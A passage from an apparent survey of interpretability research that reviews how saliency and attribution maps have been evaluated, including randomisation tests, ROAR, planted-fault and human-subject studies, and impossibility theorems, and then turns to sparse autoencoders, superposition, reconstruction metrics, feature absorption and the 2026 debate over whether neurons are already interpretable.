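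Randomising the top layers may also leave much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, nothing above them can, so an accurate map should give that pixel a low score before and after randomisation. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network and found that its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. An accurate map should then change only slightly, but that similarity would count against it in the test.

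They then compared the randomisation test's ranking with that of a version of the deletion test. In each of 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. On three networks, guided backpropagation and several kinds of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation had done worse than those three methods in the randomisation test.

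This result doesn't show that guided backpropagation explains the network's choice. Blurring removes edges, so a map that highlights the edges of the only object in a photograph could do well without depending on the class. Binder and colleagues' objections also don't apply to the panda experiment, because Nie and colleagues did not randomise the network there.

### Repairs to the model randomisation test

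In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. They averaged each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it, so that noise could no longer improve a method's score, and they randomised the network from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse on the revised test, which is consistent with Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise explains only a small part of the differences.

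The second repair does not compare maps directly. It measures the entropy of each map, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values, and computes

(entropy for the random network − entropy for the trained network) / entropy for the trained network.

The score is the proportional increase in a map's disorder when the network is randomized, so a rise from 4 to 5 gives 0.25. Hedström and colleagues expect a good map to become more disordered when the network does. They tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently the best. Even with every layer random, none of the maps became as disordered as pure noise. The new score avoids the problem with SSIM, but it assumes that an accurate map of a random network should be disordered, and nobody has a set of correct maps to check this against.

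### What passing and failing mean

Researchers still use the model randomisation test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of whether an explanation reflects the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applied it to a new method because the method's maps resembled the output of an edge detector. On 100 photographs, the maps for trained and random networks had an average correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected hardly overlapped. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the test's known shortcomings and uses it only as a complementary check.

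Binder and colleagues accept the original idea that changing the network should change its explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass, because a bigger change may just mean more noise.

A map that fails the test is unsuitable for some uses but may still suit others. If it ignores the last layers, it cannot help anyone find a fault in those layers or explain why the network chose one class over another. Sixt and colleagues suggest that ignoring the later layers may do little harm for brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, because the disease affects the whole brain and simple local patterns are enough to predict it. Adebayo and colleagues add that a map that ignores the weights may still reveal something about the network's architecture.

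Passing is a much weaker result, since a map of fresh random noise would pass. A small change to a method can also be enough to make it pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the possible classes compete for each pixel. Existing methods pass with this change, even though their maps are "not too different" from the old ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both original tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for downstream tasks.

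## Did attribution maps help people find faults in models?

An attribution map can help an engineer find faults in a classifier only if it highlights pixels that matter and the engineer learns something from seeing them. From 2018 onwards, researchers tested whether maps met these requirements by retraining networks, planting faults in them, and showing maps to people.

### Removing pixels and retraining the network

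A deletion curve can fall simply because the damaged images look unfamiliar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images looking unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

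Hooker and colleagues designed their own test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The researcher replaces the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, trains a new network from scratch on each set of damaged images, and records its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. They used ROAR to test 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, and compared them with a random ranking and an edge detector, which both ignore the network.

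| Ranking used to remove 90% of pixels | Accuracy on ImageNet after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.41% |

Removing the pixels that the three standard methods ranked highest did less damage than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better than random either. Two variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance across the copies. Squaring a single map made it only slightly better than random, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain the rest of the improvement.

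ROAR measures how much information the removed pixels contain, which can differ from what the original network used. Suppose every photograph has its label printed in two corners and the network uses only the left one. An accurate map highlights the left corner, but once that corner is removed, a retrained network can learn to use the right one and lose no accuracy. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes another problem with ROAR, that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a method removes pixels on the left for one class and on the right for another, the retrained network can tell the classes apart by the position of the hole. Random removal leaves no such clue, which may be why some maps did worse than random.

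The results also depend on which methods researchers include. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and found Grad-CAM among the best methods. Integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying its axioms. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split, but suggests that Grad-CAM scores well partly because its maps are smooth. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised that method's score to about Grad-CAM's level.

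### Planting faults in a classifier

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, built faults into image classifiers so that they would know what a map should show. In one experiment, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could then classify images of the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. The maps attributed much of the classification to the background, so they reflected this fault.

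Each method's score depended on how the researchers defined the correct map. When the correct map assigned all attribution to the background, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared had a structural similarity (SSIM) to it below 0.08, while the other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. When the researchers weighted the correct map by each method's own attributions for the empty background, VarGrad rose to 0.98, the highest score of any method.

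Maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the maps for a mislabelled image with those from a network trained on its correct label. Their structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps were little help in detecting the error.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With plain gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps for the second model highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended it. Participants more firmly rejected models trained on wrong labels, mainly because the predictions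 were visibly wrong. The researchers caution that people might rely more on maps for subjects they know less well than dogs.

### Faults that the user does not suspect

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considered an engineer who receives a faulty medical model and doesn't know what the fault is. The researchers trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of the hand, and marked the X-rays of one age group with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the mark to a clean image switched the prediction to that group more than 85% of the time. In a sound network, the mark switched the prediction to that group less than 10% of the time. They repeated the experiment with X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs.

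The researchers then used SSIM to compare maps in situations that an engineer might face. These are the results for plain gradient maps and the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| Situation | Maps compared | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, X-ray with the tag | The network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 |
| Sound network, X-ray with the tag | The network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 |
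| X-ray without the tag | The faulty network's map and the sound network's map | 0.37 |

An engineer who suspects that the network relies on the tag can choose an X-ray that contains it. The map will highlight the tag, but it will do so almost as clearly when the network ignores it. Without that suspicion, an engineer may look only at X-rays that lack the tag. The two networks' maps do differ on these images (SSIM 0.37), but the engineer has only one network's maps and no tag to see. The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag, and no attribution method revealed it reliably even when the researchers knew to look for it.

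*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. But even if explanations from faulty and sound models differ measurably, a person still has to recognise the fault from one model's explanations.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median to 3, with or without the warning, which is not a clear rejection. The only group with a median of 2 had both the warning and TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines. TCAV can reveal that a model relies on the hospital tag only if the user thinks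 to test for it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible fault if the user knows about it in advance. Such a user can also test for the fault more directly by covering the tag and seeing whether the prediction changes. This avoids the false alarms that the maps gave for sound networks.

### Predicting a model's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured understanding by whether people could predict a model's answers. Their 1,150 online participants studied images together with the model's answers, and most also saw a map for each image. They then predicted the model's answers for new images without maps, so that the maps could not reveal the answers. The utility score divides the accuracy of people who trained with maps by that of people who trained without them, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.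 A control group saw maps that were computed without the model and marked whatever was visually striking in the image.

The first task used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that people could not separate by shape. The third used a model that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of its answers were wrong.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
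|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Attribution maps sometimes helped people predict a model's answers. After three rounds of training on huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the model's answers, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave smaller but statistically significant improvements on leaves, and no method helped on foxes.

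Deletion scores did not predict which methods would be useful to people, and some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. Snow and grass look different, so a highlighted background is enough to suggest the rule. If a map highlights an ear on each of two foxes, people still can't tell whether the ear's shape, colour or size matters. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

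These results qualify the pattern in the spurious-correlation experiments. Maps are most useful for checking a fault the user already suspects, but they can also reveal an unsuspected one if the highlighted feature is easy to recognise, like snow behind a wolf rather than a slight blur.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether a more accurate map improves people's understanding. They simulated both the data and the classifier so that they could set the map's accuracy exactly. Their 200 participants saw a wavy line with one stretch highlighted and predicted whether the AI would put it in class A or B. The class depended on whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. Participants were right 69.0% of the time when the highlight covered exactly that stretch, 62.5% when it overlapped the stretch by 85%, 54.4% at 70%, and 52.5%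 at 55%. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

The difference between 85% and 100% overlap was statistically inconclusive, so a small gain in a map's accuracy may not help its users. Even among the 51 participants who saw perfect maps, only 14 could name the pattern that decided the class.

### Why an attribution may do no better than guessing

Someone who wants to correct a model or contest its decision often needs to know what would happen if one input changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular attribution methods cannot guarantee an answer to this question. Their main theorem has three conditions:

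- The attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input element, each element gets the score it would get on its own.
- At least one reference input (SHAP averages over many) lies outside the small range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

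Suppose a lender's model takes only an applicant's income *x* and outputs a score *f*(*x*). The applicant has *x* = 1, and the reference input is *x* = 0. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output between these two inputs, so income's attribution must be *f*(1) − *f*(0), however *f* behaves at other incomes.

| Model | *f*(0) | *f*(1) | Attribution | Effect of slightly more income |
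|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: *f*(*x*) = *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | Score rises |
| B: rises from 0 to 1.5 at *x* = 0.75, then falls by 2 per unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | Score falls |
| C: falls from 2 to 0.75 at *x* = 0.75, then follows A | 2 | 1 | −1 | Score rises |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but more income helps the applicant under A and hurts them under B. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant, but their attributions have opposite signs. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether more income would help.

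The theorem covers any rule for deciding between two possible local behaviours from the attribution alone. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of detecting a behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity its lowest chance of correctly ruling it out in any model with the alternative. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip does equally well, with 0.5 for both.

This result concerns the worst case, so it leaves open how often the methods fail on networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tables of data and three image collections. They tested how well each method's attributions predicted whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad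 and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on images. The image test was hard because it concerned single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a map.

The theorem also does not apply to plain gradients, which correctly predict the effect of a small enough change. How small the change must be depends on the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, count an explanation as informative only if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. By this standard, a gradient at one point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. It becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's slope and curvature are small. Explanations can also become informative if they are guaranteed to hold for a whole region around the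 input.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the end task first and then querying the model directly. For example, a user can test whether a pixel matters by trying random values for it and checking whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. This method requires a limit on how fast the output can change. In one of their examples, a model's output can change no faster than its input, and the user wants to know whether changing pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five tries if only one pixel is involved. For ten pixels that may act together, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 tries. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method works best for someone who already suspects a small part of the input.

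Scoring groups of inputs together may be another way to improve attribution maps. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring each input separately can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and proves a positive result for group scores.

### Attribution methods in 2025 and 2026

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of the systems, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In one study of 35 neurosurgeons, SmoothGrad maps added no significant benefit beyond the AI's prediction. The evidence was stronger for explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts, though Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence as a whole "methodologically fragile".

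Researchers now also use attribution methods to score the words in a language model's prompt, but the methods still disagree. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared six of them on text classifiers and found that some favour certain words or positions, depending on the method, the model and the random seed used in training.

Many tests of these methods derive from the deletion curve. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six language models using four such measures, including one that checks whether the highest-scoring words are enough to preserve the output. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes these comparisons fairer by having every method keep the same amount of the prompt on average. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025)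 introduces a method that beat a simpler one in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average. Those comparisons measured how altering the prompt changed the model's output, which does not establish whether the scores would help a developer find a fault.

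## How did understanding become reconstruction and sparsity?

An attribution map can show that snow mattered to the label "wolf", but not how the network used the snow to reach that label. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer networks, wanted to describe those internal steps, so they had to break a network into parts that each mean something. The obvious part to start with was the neuron, a single unit that outputs one number.

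Many neurons turned out to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model trained for the paper, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Knowing that one is active reveals little about what the network has detected.

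### Superposition

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A layer of 512 neurons can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another. It can hold many more if they are only nearly at right angles, but then each active feature interferes with measurements of the others.

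For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero.

| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Readings of the three features |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
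| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The first neuron's activation changes no matter which feature is active, so the neuron looks polysemantic. The readings are exact when one feature is active, too weak when two are, and useless when all three are. Superposition therefore helps a network only if the network's features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. Many concepts in text are rare enough. For example, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data.

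If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a large set, researchers may be able to recover those directions from many activations. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning and dates from the 1990s. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a complete list of a model's features might eventually let researchers explain the model's computations and guarantee that it would not deceive anyone. The paper calls this an "ambitious dream" and its own method a step towards it.

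Bricken and colleagues first tried to train language models without superposition by allowing only a few neurons to be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a model with a single on-off neuron shows why. Suppose four equally common features each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model can assign that feature's token a probability of 1, but it must otherwise split its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though no directions overlap, so a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that they should leave the language model unchanged and train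 a second network to decompose its activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

That second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It receives an activation vector *x* and computes the activation of each of its own units, called latents:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*).

It then rebuilds the original vector from them:

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*.

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c*. Each column of *D* is the direction of one latent, so the reconstruction *x̂* adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. An SAE usually has many more latents than *x* has numbers. Bricken and colleagues' largest SAE had 131,072 latents for 512 neurons.

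Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, adds up the latents' activations, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the latents' activations tiny and the directions long. The autoencoder is trained on the model's activations from ordinary text, without labels. Neither term measures whether a person can understand the latents. Researchers hope that a code with few active latents will use the model's own features because the model's activations are made of those features.

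Researchers grade the result with three numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance compares the error with that of always predicting the mean activation vector *x̄*:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖².

It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for predicting the mean.

Loss recovered measures how well the language model works when it has to run on the reconstruction. A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. The researchers record it for the original model, for the model with *x̂* in place of *x*, and for the model with the layer's activations set to zero. Then

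loss recovered = (zeroed loss − reconstruction loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss).

### Why 95% recovered can be a poor result

If a model has a loss of 2.4, and zeroing a layer raises it to 10 while replacing the layer's output with the reconstruction raises it to 2.8, then the loss recovered is (10 − 2.8) / (10 − 2.4) = 7.2 / 7.6, or about 95%.

The result looks different when expressed as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Perplexity rises by about half, from 11.0 for the original model to 16.4 for the model with the reconstruction.

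The score looks good because the baseline is so poor. A loss of 10 corresponds to a perplexity of about 22,000, which is close to picking a token at random from the whole vocabulary. A reconstruction that preserves only the crudest information will close most of the gap between that baseline and the original model's loss. If the baseline were a loss of 4, the same reconstruction would score 75%.

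Real autoencoders show the same gap. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with an autoencoder's reconstructions, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula, but GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Gao and colleagues considered this comparison more natural than loss recovered, and put the 98.2% in a footnote "for completeness".

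Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model's effective training compute by more than 90%, and sometimes by more than 99%. Bushnaq adds that measuring loss on a linear scale hides this, because lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.5 is much harder than lowering it from 5.0 to 4.5. Tracing how latents in different layers affect one another requires inserting several SAEs at once, which may degrade the model further. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed in reply but said that converting a loss into compute requires a scaling curve that is hard to obtain, so Nanda reports the change in loss instead.

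### From existence proof to yardstick

The first papers relied on more than these scores. Bricken and colleagues spent most of their effort on individual latents, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was most active. Turning it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic latent. The researchers chose the Arabic latent partly because it was easy to analyse, and presented it as an existence proof.

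Bricken and colleagues also listed three conditions for a useful decomposition. People should be able to say when each latent is active, its effects on later layers should fit that description, and the latents together should account for much of what the layer does. Explained variance and loss recovered relate only to the last condition. L0 is only a proxy for the first, since nobody had shown that fewer active latents are easier to describe. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single number to guide their work and had "yet to find anything satisfactory". One candidate, the total information needed to describe the SAE's output and its errors, did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They took no position on whether features really exist inside models or are only a convenient description.

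Cunningham and colleagues made a stronger claim. Their latents scored higher than neurons and other directions when a language model graded how well it could describe them, and they concluded that researchers can resolve superposition with a method that scales. But their appendix contains a reason for doubt. If activations were made of a definite set of features, one might expect the curve of error against L0 to bend where the SAE had found all of them and extra latents stopped helping. The curve was smooth every time, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

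That curve soon became the standard way to compare SAEs. A researcher trains several SAEs with different values of λ, plots error against L0 for each, and considers a new design better if its curve lies below the old one. Researchers first tried to fix a side effect of the L1 penalty. Suppose a feature is present with strength *a* and only one latent, with activation *z*, represents it. Training then minimises (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = *a* − λ/2. The penalty makes the latent too weak by λ/2, even though the SAE found the right direction.

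Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated SAE (2024) avoids this by deciding which latents are active separately from how strongly each one is active. Two other designs change the rule for switching latents off. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can drop the L1 penalty and choose L0 directly. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero below a threshold and leaves it unchanged above. Here are the three rules applied to four latents, with encoder outputs of 5, 2, 0.3 and −1 on one token and 5, 0.4, 0.3 and −1 on another:

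| Rule | Latents kept on the first token | Latents kept on the second token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 2, 0.3 | 5, 0.4, 0.3 |
| TopK with *k* = 2 | 5, 2 | 5, 0.4 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 | 5, 2 | 5 |

TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, even simple ones, which Gao and colleagues call "likely suboptimal". JumpReLU can vary the number, but training has to approximate the gradient for the threshold. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, all the newer designs had better curves than the ReLU version. TopK did best overall, although Gated SAEs roughly matched it on reconstruction error.

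Researchers were also making SAEs much larger. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents, but Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of them were in use. The rest were dead, meaning that they had not been active once in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE. They also found that reconstruction error falls predictably as researchers add latents or computing power, which gave interpretability a measure that engineers could steadily improve by scaling up.

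Gao and colleagues warned against treating this as the aim. They wrote that the end goal is to find features useful for applications, and that comparing the errors of SAEs of different sizes is unfair because a larger set of latents makes a low error easier to reach. They proposed other measures, such as whether some latent matches a known concept, whether a simple text pattern predicts when a latent is active, and how many output tokens change when a researcher turns it off. More latents generally improved all of these. How sparse an SAE should be depended on the measure, because raising L0 made latents harder to describe with text patterns but improved the match with known concepts and concentrated each latent's effects on fewer tokens.

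### How a better score can mean worse latents

Gao and colleagues give an extreme case in which an SAE gets perfect scores even though its latents are worthless. If an SAE had infinitely many latents, it could have one pointing exactly at every activation vector. It could then rebuild each vector from a single latent, giving an L0 of 1 and an explained variance of 1. But the SAE would be a lookup table, because each latent would stand for only one direction and nothing would connect the latents for two sentences about the same subject.

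In two dimensions, a hundred latents are enough to reconstruct any vector almost perfectly using only one of them. If they are evenly spaced around a circle, every vector is within 1.8 degrees of a latent, so the error is at most sin²(1.8°), or 0.1% of the vector's squared length. The number of latents needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so real SAEs have far too few latents to do this. But the example shows that a better reconstruction-sparsity curve doesn't always mean better latents.

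Feature absorption is a more practical problem. Suppose a model represents "animal" with a direction *a* and "pig" with a perpendicular direction *p*, both of length one. The word "creature" produces the activations *a*, and "pig" produces *a* + *p*, since a pig is also an animal. One SAE learns a latent for each direction. Another learns an "animal" latent that stays off for pigs and a "pig" latent that points along *a* + *p*.

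| Word | Activations | SAE with separate latents | SAE with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "creature" | *a* | animal = 1 | animal = 1 |
| "pig" | *a* + *p* | animal = 1, pig = 1 | pig = 1.41 |

Both SAEs rebuild both words exactly, so they have the same explained variance and loss recovered. On "pig", the second SAE has one active latent instead of two and an L1 penalty of 1.41λ instead of 2λ. Its encoder only has to compute *a* · *x* − *p* · *x* for the "animal" latent, which gives 1 for "creature" and 0 for "pig". Training will therefore tend towards the second SAE. Replacing the L1 penalty with TopK doesn't help, because an SAE that needs one fewer latent on "pig" can use the spare one to reduce the error elsewhere.

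Someone who used the second SAE's "animal" latent to detect animals would miss every pig. The mistake would be hard to notice because the latent is active only on animals. Bricken and colleagues saw similar gaps in 2023, when their Arabic-script latent failed to respond to "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", in several places where another Arabic latent was active instead. Matryoshka SAEs, a later design, are meant to reduce absorption by requiring small groups of latents to reconstruct the activations without the rest.

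Absorption is an error only if the model uses a separate "animal" direction. If later layers use "pig" as a single unit, the combined latent would describe the model better. Researchers cannot tell which is true from the scores, because both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. They need to either know the true features in advance, which is possible with artificial data, or test how later layers use the directions.

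### The return to neurons in 2026

All this work assumed that neurons were too tangled to study directly. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce the idea of superposition, rejected that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that the neurons in Inception v1 were tangled because of flaws in the network's architecture, not superposition, and that weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse. Using later improvements to the architecture, with the same network size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

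Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. They treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and about 90% of these halves appear to have one main job. Many apparently unrelated jobs turn out to have developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata cautions that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job. The second choice is also a weakness of the argument, since a researcher who knows how a neuron's jobs developed can find unity in almost any mixture. *Media Monitor*, a news digest (2026), relays reactions from MIT Technology Review's report on the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center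 estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave firmer evidence from another Qwen model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A second model, given a written description of a neuron, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

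In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) again measured sparsity. It allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons each one needed. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. A person who wants to follow everything the model does with one token has to deal with all of those neurons, however small their share. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the parts of a model responsible for particular behaviours and found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

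Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, questioned how people had judged neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model looks polysemantic because it is active both for a password-cracking program and for the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In Part 2, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

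These findings weaken the case for some SAEs more than others. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on neurons, and if neurons are already readable, such SAEs have less to add. Cunningham and colleagues and Gao and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. The residual stream has no neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues found its individual coordinates no more interpretable than random directions. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not into the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, researchers still need some way to decompose the residual stream.

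## How did a language model come to grade interpretability?

A program can compute explained variance and L0 without anyone knowing what a single latent responds to. To find that out, researchers at first read the texts that activated a latent and judged whether those texts had something in common. At one minute per latent, one person would need about 130 working years to get through the 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4.

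OpenAI had already faced this problem with the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that has 307,200 of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to interpret the neurons and to check the interpretations.

### Explain, simulate, score

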